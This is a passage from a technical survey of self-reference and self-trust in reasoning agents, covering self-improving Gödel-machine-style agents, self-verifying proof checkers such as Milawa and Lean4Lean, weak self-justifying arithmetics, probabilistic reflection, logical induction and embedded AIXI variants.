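The DGM also relies on the assumption that agents better at coding tasks are better at improving themselves. The correlation of 0.285 suggests that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could make an agent's behaviour less and less like what its designers intended. They ran all agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no harmful behaviour.

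Isolation and the archive limit the harm from mistakes, because the DGM can discard a bad agent and return to an earlier one. Schmidhuber designed his machine for a harder case, in which it has only one life and testing a single way of behaving could take up all of it. Proofs let the machine compare options that it didn't have time to try.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) recovers part of the guarantee statistically. Its system separates proposing changes from testing them, and sets a limit on risk for the whole series of changes. It accepts a change only if the evidence is strong enough for that change's share of the limit. The guarantee applies only to the objective the system measures, and it depends on statistical assumptions. Stricter tests take longer and reject more changes that would have helped.

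## Theorem provers that verify themselves

A Gödel machine is only as reliable as the code that checks its proofs, because an invalid proof could lead it to rewrite itself disastrously. Proof assistants, the programs in which people write and check formal proofs, have the same weakness. Several teams have therefore tried to prove that a proof checker is correct, sometimes using the checker itself.

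### Kernels

A proof assistant contains a lot of software that helps people find proofs. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that nobody has to trust most of it, because a small program called the kernel checks every step of the finished proof against the axioms and rules, and rejects the proof if it is invalid. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines a soundness bug as a bug in the kernel that lets someone prove a false statement. The kernel also doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended.

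*Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 1995) describes an influential design from the 1970s called LCF, after the Edinburgh prover that introduced it. The prover's programming language has a data type for theorems, and only the basic rules of inference can create a theorem. HOL has eight of these rules. It is a prover for higher-order logic, which allows statements about all functions or all properties, as well as about all objects. Users can write any program to build proofs. If the program has a mistake, it may fail, but it can't create a false theorem.

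### Full proofs and verified shortcuts

In an LCF-style prover, every proof has to go through the basic rules, even when there is an obvious shortcut. Harrison gives the example of formulas that contain only variables and "if and only if". Such a formula is provable exactly when each variable occurs an even number of times, so (p ↔ q) ↔ (q ↔ p) is provable, but an LCF-style prover still has to derive it step by step. With reflection, the prover proves once that a program that counts each variable's occurrences approves only provable formulas. It can then run that program instead of deriving each formula.

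Let C(φ) mean that the program accepts φ. The prover proves C(φ) → □φ, runs the program to establish C(φ), and so has a proof of □φ. It then needs a new rule that infers φ from a proof of □φ. This rule is weaker than the reflection principle, because it applies only once □φ has a proof. Harrison shows that the rule adds no new theorems if, whenever the theory proves that a number with some checkable property exists, such a number does exist. In that case, a proof of □φ guarantees that φ has a proof, and the rule only saves the work of writing that proof out.

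The predicate □ must describe only proofs that don't use the new rule. If it also covered proofs that do, the theory would prove □□φ → □φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem it would then prove every □φ, and by the rule it would prove every φ. A prover that reasons about its own uses of the rule therefore needs a second predicate, then a third, and so on.

Harrison doubted that provers needed reflection in practice. A program can search for a proof by any method, and only the proof it finds has to go through the basic rules. He chose one algorithm because it suits LCF badly, and full proofs still took only about 40 times as long as a direct program. Reflection also requires a proof about the program that runs, with its finite memory and machine arithmetic. In 1995 Harrison knew of no substantial example.

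### Milawa

Jared Davis built the prover Milawa by reflection. It starts with a simple proof checker, A, that accepts only the basic steps of its logic. Davis added a series of checkers, B, C and so on, each of which accepts larger steps than the one before. Milawa uses A to check a proof that whenever B accepts a proof of φ, there is also a proof of φ that A would accept. It then uses B to check a proof of the corresponding theorem about C. The last checker is a full theorem prover that can search for proofs, and Davis had used it beforehand to find the proofs about the earlier checkers.

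Milawa therefore replaces part of itself only after a proof, as a Gödel machine would, but it avoids the Löbian obstacle. The proof only has to show that B can prove only what A can already prove. That would hold even if A's logic were inconsistent, so Milawa, unlike a Gödel machine, can switch to its successor without proving that its own theorems are true.

The theorems about B and C leave open whether A's logic is sound. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Myreen and Davis used another prover, HOL4, to prove that the logic is sound and that the kernel, about 2,000 lines of Lisp, follows it. They then combined this with an earlier proof about a Lisp system written in machine code to prove that Milawa prints only true statements when it runs on that system. In a longer article with the same title, Davis and Myreen (2015) call this the most comprehensive evidence of a prover's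 soundness up to that time.

HOL4's higher-order logic can prove Milawa's logic sound without any new axiom. Gödel's second theorem doesn't rule this out, because higher-order logic is stronger than Milawa's logic. Readers still have to trust HOL4 and its description of the processor.

### Higher-order logic about itself

A proof in higher-order logic that higher-order logic is sound has no stronger theory to rely on. In 2006 Harrison found two ways around this for HOL Light, a prover with a kernel of about 400 lines. He first used HOL Light to prove the consistency of a version of its logic without the axiom that an infinite set exists. He then added an axiom to HOL Light that supplies a much larger universe of sets, and used the extended system to prove the original logic consistent. In both cases the theory used for the proof is stronger than the theory it describes. Harrison's model of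 the kernel left out the rules for introducing definitions.

Using a prover to check itself can be worthwhile, even though an unsound prover could prove that it was sound. In practice, a mistake in the kernel is likely to show up as a step that nobody can prove. Harrison's 1995 survey reports that von Wright found a few errors in the core of HOL just by writing down, in HOL, what counts as a HOL proof.

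In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented Candle, a verified copy of HOL Light. It runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. They proved in HOL4 that everything Candle presents as a theorem is valid in higher-order logic, and the proof covers the whole system down to machine code. It assumes that a large enough universe of sets exists, which can't be proved in higher-order logic.

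These results show that provable formulas are true in every model of the logic. They don't let HOL4 move from "the formula φ is provable" to φ itself. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) supplied this step:

1. Assume that a certain large cardinal exists, and use it to build a particular model of higher-order logic inside HOL4.
2. For the given φ, prove that the formula φ is true in this model if and only if φ.
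3. If the formula φ is provable, it is true in every model, and so in this one.
4. So if the formula φ is provable, then φ.

This is the reflection principle, but it covers only proofs that don't use the large cardinal. As in a descending tower of theories, an agent that reasons with the large cardinal could use the principle to approve a successor only if that successor reasons without one. Fallenstein and Kumar also extend the principle to a technique for verifying programs that replace themselves. This extension requires an infinite series of large cardinals.

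### Lean4Lean

Lean's official kernel is a C++ program. Carneiro (2024) wrote a second kernel, Lean4Lean, in Lean itself, so that people could use Lean to prove theorems about its own proof checker. Lean4Lean took 59 minutes to check Lean's main mathematical library, while the C++ kernel took 45.

Verifying a checker means asking whether the program follows Lean's rules and, separately, whether those rules are consistent. The final version by Carneiro addresses the first question by proving in Lean that the main functions accept something as a proof of a statement only if it is one by Lean's rules. The work doesn't yet cover inductive types, with which users define new kinds of object such as lists, or the code that adds new definitions and theorems to those already accepted. It also depends on some conjectures about the rules. Carneiro published a proof of these in 2019, but it contained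 an error.

Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out this part, because proving that a program follows its rules correctly doesn't prove that the rules are consistent. Carneiro's 2019 work also showed that Lean is consistent if ZFC remains consistent with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals added, and the error doesn't affect this result. Carneiro (2025), in a summary of the project, notes that the argument is still only on paper. Even once formalised, it would need an assumption that Lean can't prove.

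Carneiro found a soundness bug while trying to verify the program. To save time, the kernel stores with each expression a number that shows whether the expression contains certain variables. This number has a fixed number of bits, so it could overflow in an expression with millions of nested layers. The program then carried on as if the number were zero, which means "no variables". The kernel would therefore treat an expression that depended on a variable as constant, which was enough to derive a contradiction. Carneiro discovered the bug after failing to prove a theorem about this number and working backwards to find out why. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

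In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, Fallenstein's co-author on the reflection principle, published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had made with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd numbers and adding one, you always reach 1. The proof was invalid, but Lean's official kernel accepted it. The release notes for Lean (2026) trace the problem to a missing check on inductive types that refer to themselves through other types.

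*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian's repost of an account by Lean's developers, adds that an older version of nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted the proof. The cause was a different bug, which nanoda's developer had fixed a week earlier. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied that part of the kernel's code. The bug was in the code, not in Lean's theory, and Carneiro hadn't verified the part of Lean4Lean that contained it. In September 2026, Lean's developers fixed three more soundness problems in the kernel, which they had found by having AI attack it.

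### Willard's weaker arithmetic

Some theories prove their own consistency. In *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, Willard (2001) calls a theory self-justifying if it is consistent and proves that it is. Getting a theory to prove its own consistency is easy, because Kleene's recursion theorem lets us add the axiom "There is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this sentence." But if we add this axiom to PA, or to most weaker theories, the result is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem.

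Willard avoids this by weakening arithmetic. Willard's theories don't prove that multiplication is total, meaning that every two numbers have a product, although PA does. They use subtraction and division instead of addition and multiplication, so their basic functions never produce a number larger than their inputs. They can still express "x + y = z" as a relation between three numbers, and they prove translated versions of all PA theorems of the form "every number has property F", where a program can check F.

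Roughly, this blocks Gödel's argument because the argument moves from one proof to longer proofs about it. Longer proofs have larger numbers as codes, and Willard's theories can't always prove that these numbers exist.

How much arithmetic a theory must give up depends on what kind of proof it calls consistent:

- If the theory gives up only the totality of multiplication, it can prove that no contradiction has a semantic tableau proof. This is a kind of proof without lemmas, so it can't first prove A and "if A, then B" and then combine them to get B.
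- To prove the same for ordinary proofs, which can use lemmas, the theory also has to give up the totality of addition. It can't even prove that every number has a successor.

There is little room to strengthen theories that prove their own consistency. The logicians Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay showed that if a consistent theory has basic arithmetic and proves that every number has a successor, it can't prove that ordinary proofs from its axioms are free of contradiction. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard, 2011) reports that natural theories with an axiom that any two numbers have a product can't prove this even for tableau proofs.

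Each of Willard's theories proves only a restricted form of the reflection principle for itself: if φ has a proof, then φ holds for all numbers that aren't too large. In one version, a number x is small enough if some number is more than twice as large as x. Every number meets this condition if doubling is total, but the theory can't prove that it is.

Willard hopes this may help explain how people can trust their own reasoning. But his theories assert their consistency as an axiom, which he describes as something like instinctive faith, short of a full proof. Anyone who wants to know that the axiom is true has to rely on a stronger theory. The theories would also be awkward for an agent that plans ahead, because with the version for ordinary proofs, it couldn't prove that every moment, if numbered in the usual way, has a next one.

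### Artemov's consistency scheme

In 2019 the logician Sergei Artemov argued that PA proves its own consistency without any weakening, if we state consistency differently. Gödel's theorem concerns the single sentence ¬□⊥. Artemov replaces it with a scheme that has one statement for each derivation D: "D does not contain 0 = 1". To prove the scheme, he requires a procedure that turns any D into a PA proof of its statement, together with a proof in PA that the procedure always works. His procedure is as follows:

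1. Find a number n such that no formula in D has a complexity greater than n.
2. Define truth for formulas of complexity up to n. PA can do this for each particular n, although by Tarski's theorem it can't define truth for all its sentences at once.
3. Prove in PA that every line of D is true in this sense, because the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, conclude that D doesn't contain it.

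Artemov points out that mathematicians often prove schemes. PA's induction principle is itself a scheme, with a separate axiom for each formula. He also argues that ¬□⊥ is stronger than consistency requires, because it covers nonstandard proofs as well. Hilbert wanted to know whether real proofs could lead to a contradiction.

One objection is that the scheme is too easy to prove. If D doesn't contain 0 = 1, PA can prove this by a direct check of D. PA can also prove, without defining truth, that it proves every statement in the scheme, because if some D did contain 0 = 1, PA would be inconsistent and would prove everything, including the false statement that D doesn't contain it. Artemov's own procedure is more informative than this shortcut, but it works equally well for the theory PA plus "PA is inconsistent". Oddly, that theory then proves its own consistency as a scheme and its own inconsistency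 as a sentence.

Artemov's result also doesn't help an agent that has to approve a successor. The agent can prove that any particular derivation contains no contradiction, but approving the successor requires a single statement about all the derivations the successor might find. PA proves "for every D, PA proves that D does not contain 0 = 1", but it can't derive "no D contains 0 = 1" from that. This is one of the four situations for which Weaver proposed a new rule of action.

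## Assigning probabilities to one's own beliefs

Most mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent, although PA can't prove it. Löb's theorem is about reasoners that either prove a sentence or don't, so a reasoner that assigns probabilities might avoid some of the limits it implies.

### Almost exact self-knowledge

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a loophole in Tarski's theorem that no consistent theory can define truth for its own language. Logicians usually respond to the theorem by defining truth for one language in another, or by leaving sentences such as the liar without a truth value. The second response also leaves many harmless sentences without one. In the draft, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz instead gave every sentence a probability.

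Let P assign a probability to each sentence, including sentences that mention P. P is coherent if its probabilities come from weights on the models of a theory T, such as ZFC. P(φ) is then the total weight of the models in which φ is true, so every theorem of T gets probability 1.

Ideally, P would know its own values exactly. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers *a* and *b*, P would give probability 1 to "*a* < P(φ) < *b*" if and only if *a* < P(φ) < *b*. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why this is impossible. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) < 1", so P gives both sentences the same probability. If P knew its values exactly, it would give probability 1 to "P(G) < 1" if and only if P(G) < 1. P(G) would then equal 1 if and only if it were below 1, which is a contradiction.

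Christiano and his co-authors therefore keep only one direction:

If *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.3, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and the same holds for any narrower interval around 0.3. But P need not assign probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) is exactly 0.3.

This small uncertainty is enough to avoid the liar paradox. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) < 0.3". If P(G) were above 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore probability 0 to G. If P(G) were below 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore probability 1 to G. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) is exactly 0.3. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes the result as a 30% chance that P(G) is slightly under 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is slightly over.

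*How to express self-referential probability* takes another approach, adapted from Saul Kripke's work on truth. In this approach, some sentences have a range of probabilities instead of a single probability, and the range can be as wide as 0 to 1.

### Why such a function exists but no program computes it

The existence proof looks for a function that agrees with a list of facts about itself:

1. Let A be the set of all coherent functions that give T probability 1. Any weighted average of two functions in A is also in A, and A is compact, a technical condition that the last step needs.
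2. For any function P in A, list every statement "*a* < P(φ) < *b*" that is true of it.
3. Let F(P) be the set of functions in A that give every statement on this list probability 1. There is always at least one, because one can take a model of T, let the symbol P in it stand for the function P, and give that model all the weight.
4. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then yields a function P that belongs to its own F(P). This P gives probability 1 to every statement on the list of facts about itself, as the reflection principle requires.

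The proof doesn't construct P, and no program could compute it. A program that computed a coherent P even roughly could sort sentences by whether their probability was high or low. All theorems would be in the first group and all refutable sentences in the second, but no program can separate theorems from refutable sentences in a theory that contains basic arithmetic. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* adds that any computable probability distribution gives the consistent outcomes a total probability of zero.

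P also has to give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle, so, like Alexander's machine, it has a property that it can't attribute to itself. Take a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were below 1, the principle would give "P(G) < 1" probability 1, and G would then have probability 1 too, which is a contradiction. So P(G) = 1. This argument can be repeated within P's own theory, where it shows that if P is coherent and satisfies the principle, then P(G) = 1 and G is false. Since P gives G probability 1, it must give probability 0 to being coherent and satisfying the principle.

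### The button again

Fallenstein found that the procrastination paradox, in which an agent keeps leaving a button for its successors to press, arises again in this logic. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a short argument for a related device, and the same steps work here. Suppose that at each step *n* the agent waits if P assigns probability 1 to the button being pressed later, and otherwise presses it. Let Bₙ be the sentence "the agent presses the button at step *n* or later".

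1. Suppose P(Bₙ) is below 1 for some *n*.
2. Bₙ₊₁ implies Bₙ, so P(Bₙ₊₁) is also below 1.
3. By the reflection principle, P is certain that P(Bₙ₊₁) is below 1, and so that the agent presses the button at step *n*.
4. So P(Bₙ) is 1, which contradicts line 1.

P(Bₙ) is therefore 1 for every *n*, and the agent always waits. P assigns probability 1 to the false statement that the agent will press the button. P is still coherent, because its information about its own values is too imprecise to exclude one of these probabilities being slightly below 1, which would be enough to make the agent press. The same imprecision is what avoids the liar paradox.

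Theories with degrees of truth can have a similar defect. The philosopher Hartry Field called one such theory the most successful so far but rejected it. Greg Restall had shown that a version with quantifiers must be ω-inconsistent, which means roughly that it implies that some number has a property, but also that 0 lacks it, 1 lacks it, and so on for every number. *Infinitesimally False* defends the theory and argues that Field gave up on it too quickly.

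### Uncertainty about what follows

A coherent function gives every theorem probability 1, however hard the theorem is to prove. Real reasoners are often uncertain about such facts. Someone may know exactly which program a computer is running and still not know its output, because they haven't had time to work it out. This is logical uncertainty, and more thinking is enough to resolve it, without any new observations.

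Standard probability theory has no room for uncertainty about logical facts. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A limited reasoner that hasn't computed the digit should presumably say about 10%. Its probabilities should also respect logical relationships between claims it can't yet prove or disprove. For example, it shouldn't give 90% to each of two claims that exclude each other. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports that researchers had achieved these two properties separately but found it difficult to get both at once.

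*Math for AI safety* (2026) connects the problem to FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates. With a limited search, FairBot either finds a proof or doesn't, and it cannot represent that a proof looks likely. If it assigned a probability to "my opponent cooperates", that probability could change during the search.

### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) solved both of MIRI's subproblems with a single condition. It starts from an old argument for probability theory, that rational beliefs should not allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose money. This demands too much of limited reasoners, because a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can make a Dutch book. The paper therefore requires protection only against bookmakers who have limited time to calculate.

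The condition has four ingredients:

- A deductive process publishes theorems day by day. On day *n*, for instance, it might publish every theorem of PA with a proof of at most *n* characters.
- A market sets a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1 for each sentence φ on each day *n*. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so the price serves as the reasoner's probability.
- A trader decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day's. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down its strategy for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*.
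- A plausible world on day *n* is a way of making every sentence true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems published so far true.

A trader exploits a market if the value of its holdings, across all days and plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

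Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem is public, every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents cost $5, but are together worth at least $10 in all plausible worlds once "φ or ψ" is publicly proved.

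### Building the market

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, some program computes a logical inductor. Their program sets the prices for day *n* as follows:

1. It takes the first *n* traders from a list that contains every efficiently computable trader. To make the list, it pairs every possible program with every possible polynomial time limit, and treats a program that runs out of time as one that doesn't trade.
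2. It makes versions of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down a version's trades whenever they could lose more than its budget in some plausible world.
3. It combines all the versions into one large trader, the trading firm. The version of trader number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars gets the weight 2^(−*k*−*b*).
4. It looks for prices at which the firm has nothing to gain. Take any set of prices, add to each the number of shares the firm would order at those prices, and cut off the result at $0 and $1. This rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some set of prices stays the same under it. At those prices, the firm buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost $0, so it can't profit in any world.
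5. The exact prices may be irrational, so the program tries rational ones until it finds a set at which the firm gains at most 2^(−*n*) dollars on day *n* in every world.

The firm gains less than $1 over all days, so it doesn't exploit the market. If some efficiently computable trader exploited the market, one of its fixed-budget versions would too. The firm would then receive a fixed share of that version's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 in total on the other versions, so it would also exploit the market. Therefore, no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market.

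The program doesn't need the meaning of any sentence. The deductive process gives it only information such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true". A trader can also improve the prices without using what the sentences mean. For example, it can buy both a sentence and its negation if together they cost much less than $1.

As a result, the market learns to price theorems near $1 before they are proved. Suppose a program can write down the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on in polynomial time. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as *n* grows, even though the proof of φₙ may be so long that it appears only well after day *n*. If the price kept dropping below 99 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and repeat. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

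### A sentence about its own price

Let χₙ be equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day *n* is below 50 cents". Suppose only one trader deals in χₙ, and it orders 10 × (0.5 − *x*) shares when the price is *x* dollars. At 40 cents, χₙ would be true, so the trader would buy one share and gain 60 cents. At 60 cents, χₙ would be false, so it would sell one share and gain 60 cents. It doesn't trade at 50 cents, so the price settles there.

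A trader that sells because χₙ is false at exactly 50 cents can lose money. If it sells an extra tenth of a share whatever the price, the price settles at 49 cents, where χₙ is true and a seller would lose money. If traders could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, no price would stop them from trading. But their strategies have to be continuous, so there is always a price in between at which they neither buy nor sell.

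Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(χₙ) approaches 50 cents as n grows. If the price kept falling below 49 cents, the sentences would be true on those days, and a trader could keep buying them for less than half of their $1 payout. In the long run the price is so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be below 50 cents. The same holds for any other threshold strictly between $0 and $1. If the threshold is 80 cents, the price approaches 80 cents, and to an efficient trader it looks 80% likely to be below the threshold.

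Wolpert's demon fails on a question like this because it has to answer yes or no. The market can give a price instead, which is reasonable, but the price still doesn't predict whether χₙ will be true. After day *n*, anyone who can calculate that day's price precisely enough can find out.

### Knowing its own prices

The theorem on introspection concerns sentences φₙ that a program can write down in polynomial time. Let *a*ₙ and *b*ₙ be probabilities that a program can specify equally quickly as continuous formulas in the market's prices. Then for any efficiently computable positive rational margins δₙ that shrink to 0, there are errors εₙ that also shrink to 0, such that for every *n*:

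- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between *a*ₙ + δₙ and *b*ₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("*a*ₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < *b*ₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) doesn't lie between *a*ₙ − δₙ and *b*ₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("*a*ₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < *b*ₙ") < εₙ.

This resembles Christiano's reflection principle, except that the margin shrinks over time instead of being infinitely small. More importantly, a program can compute these probabilities, unlike Christiano's. The tradeoff is that the market only assigns probabilities close to 1 to true statements about its own prices, and only after it has had time to learn.

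### Trusting its own axioms

Suppose the deductive process publishes the theorems of a consistent theory T, such as PA. Let *f* be any computable function, however fast it grows. Then:

Pₙ("T has no proof of a contradiction with *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols") approaches 1.

Gödel's second theorem doesn't rule this out, because each of these statements can be proved in T by checking all the short proofs. The market's prices reflect the pattern long before anyone could complete the checks. The same happens with other consistent theories, including stronger ones, so a market based on PA comes to assign high probability to the corresponding statements about ZFC if ZFC is consistent.

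A program that treats every theory as consistent until it finds a contradiction would pass the same test, but it would be wrong about each inconsistent theory until then. If a program can efficiently list inconsistent theories, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day *n* to the consistency of the *n*th theory approaches 0 as *n* grows, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by day *n*.

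By contrast, if T is sound, it neither proves nor refutes the general statement "T is consistent", and a logical inductor's probability for any such sentence settles strictly between 0 and 1. The inductor therefore becomes nearly certain that there is no contradiction up to any given length, but it never becomes certain that there is none at all. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner's belief in a general claim should approach certainty as the reasoner sees all its instances confirmed. No computable method can do this while also having consistent beliefs in the limit.

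### Trusting its later prices

A logical inductor doesn't expect to change its mind in any particular direction. For a later day *f*(*n*), Pₙ(φₙ) gets ever closer to the price that the market expects φₙ to have on that day. (The program that works out *f*(*n*) may take time polynomial in *f*(*n*).)

The self-trust theorem goes further, and is the nearest counterpart to the reflection principle. Let *p*ₙ be a sequence of rational thresholds of the same kind as *a*ₙ above. Let Iₙ be 0 if the price of φₙ on day *f*(*n*) is at most *p*ₙ, 1 if it is above *p*ₙ by at least δₙ, and a number in between if it is only slightly above. Let Tₙ be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and let Eₙ be the market's expected value on day *n*. Then, with an error that shrinks to 0:

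Eₙ(Tₙ × Iₙ) ≥ *p*ₙ × Eₙ(Iₙ)

Roughly, the market's current probability for φₙ, conditional on its later probability for φₙ being above 95%, is at least 95%, even if its current unconditional probability for φₙ is low. This reading holds only if Eₙ(Iₙ) stays well above 0. Otherwise, the error, though shrinking, may be as large as the quantities it affects.

The theorem would be false if Iₙ jumped from 0 to 1 at a sharp threshold instead of changing gradually. Let φₙ be equivalent to "the price of φₙ on day *f*(*n*) is below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, so conditional on such a price, the market should give φₙ a probability near 0 rather than at least 50%. Conditional only on the later price being extremely close to 50 cents, the market gives φₙ a probability of about 50%.

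An agent that uses the reflection principle to approve a successor has to accept that whatever the successor proves is true. A logical inductor trusts its later beliefs in a similar way, but it avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem because its trust is only approximate and makes exceptions for paradoxical sentences. This result covers the inductor's own later beliefs, not the actions of a successor. Garrabrant and colleagues call this form of self-trust a subtle subject that deserves its own paper.

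### Limits of the market

Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the algorithm for practical use. To set one day's prices, it goes through lists of rational numbers one by one, testing each against every combination of truth values for the sentences the firm trades. They compare the algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which describes an ideal method that no computer can run but that resembles useful techniques for combining the advice of many experts.

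A faster version would still offer only long-run guarantees. A logical inductor still satisfies the criterion if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so the criterion doesn't limit how bad the prices can be on any particular day.

There can't even be a general method for working out how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem φ and every margin ε, a day after which the price of φ always stays above 1 − ε. Then one could find out whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof, and succeeds if the sentence is a theorem. The second looks for a margin ε and a day after the calculated one on which the price is no higher than 1 − ε. It succeeds if the sentence isn't a theorem, because the price then settles below $1. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of a theory like PA.

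The algorithm also can't focus its computation on a chosen question, such as a particular conjecture whose probability a user wants. An agent with a decision to make would need to do this.

Logical induction also doesn't explain how to reason about actions the agent won't take. A deterministic agent would have to reason from an impossible supposition, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how well a logical inductor can do that. The logical inductor that keeps taking the five-dollar bill shows that good beliefs about what is true don't guarantee good answers about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

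## Bayesian agents that count themselves among their hypotheses

A logical inductor can assign sensible probabilities to claims about its own prices, but it doesn't choose actions. AIXI, Hutter's ideal Bayesian agent, chooses actions, but it considers only computable environments, none of which can contain it.

### Why AIXI falls outside its own hypotheses

AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, using estimates that never decrease. A program can approximate AIXI's overall prediction, the weighted average of these environments' probabilities, in the same way. Choosing an action is harder because it requires comparing expected rewards, and no program can determine which is higher while its estimates can still change.

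Bayesian learning is guaranteed to succeed only in environments that the agent considers possible. If the prior gives the true environment any positive probability *w*, the agent's predictions almost surely converge to the true probabilities, even if the environment is unstable or contains other agents that are learning. The expected total prediction error, measured in bits, is at most −log₂ *w*, so it is at most ten bits for an environment with a prior probability of 1/1,024. If the world contains a second AIXI, the prior doesn't include the true environment, and the guarantee no longer applies.

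### The grain of truth problem

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins the round if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose that both players are Bayesians who play deterministically, and that each gives the other's actual strategy a positive prior probability. Each then learns to predict the other and wins almost every round, which is impossible because only one player can win a round. So if both play deterministically, at least one must give the other's actual strategy zero prior probability. Choosing by coin toss would avoid the contradiction, but a Bayesian never has a positive reason to do so, because some deterministic action is always at least as good.

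In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer named the missing condition a "grain of truth". It requires each player's prior to give positive probability to the strategies that the others actually follow. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if Bayesian players meet this condition in an endlessly repeated game and can see each other's moves, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a single round of matching pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins.

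The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Adding the missing strategies one by one doesn't work. If we add the matcher's missing best response, the mismatcher's beliefs change, and so does its best response, which may now be missing.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give an example of a small class of strategies that contains the best response to any beliefs about its members. The class consists of the strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperate up to some round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The class of all strategies also contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member a positive probability.

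### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its own world is to have it predict its own actions as well as its observations. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls this agent Joint AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take actions as input and print percepts (an observation and a reward), while Joint AIXI's hypotheses print the whole history of alternating actions and percepts. Joint AIXI evaluates an action using the probability of each percept given the history so far and that action.

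Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this design fails. One reason to doubt the design is that no program can carry out the calculation Joint AIXI uses to choose its actions, so it may have no hypothesis that generates its own history. Wyeth and Hutter had no useful guarantee about the actions, so they treated the actions as if an adversary had picked them and asked whether the agent would still learn to predict the percepts.

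Joint AIXI can fail to learn to predict its percepts even in a trivial environment that copies the agent's actions, returning 1 when it plays 1 and 0 when it plays 0. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that Joint AIXI gives to the first *t* correct percepts together falls to 0 as *t* grows. For AIXI, the same probability always stays above some fixed positive number, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses. The sequence of actions can't be computable, since otherwise one of Joint AIXI's programs would print the entire history and the agent would learn to predict it.

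Normalising Joint AIXI's predictions removes this failure. Its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some of its programs stop printing. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum. Wyeth and Hutter show that in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, the normalised version's probability for the correct next percept approaches 1, whatever actions are taken.

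Together, the two results show that Joint AIXI goes wrong in the copying environment because it keeps giving substantial probability to there being no next bit. The normalised probability of the correct bit approaches 1, so the wrong bit's probability before normalisation must become negligible. The rest of the probability missing from the correct bit belongs to histories that end at that point.

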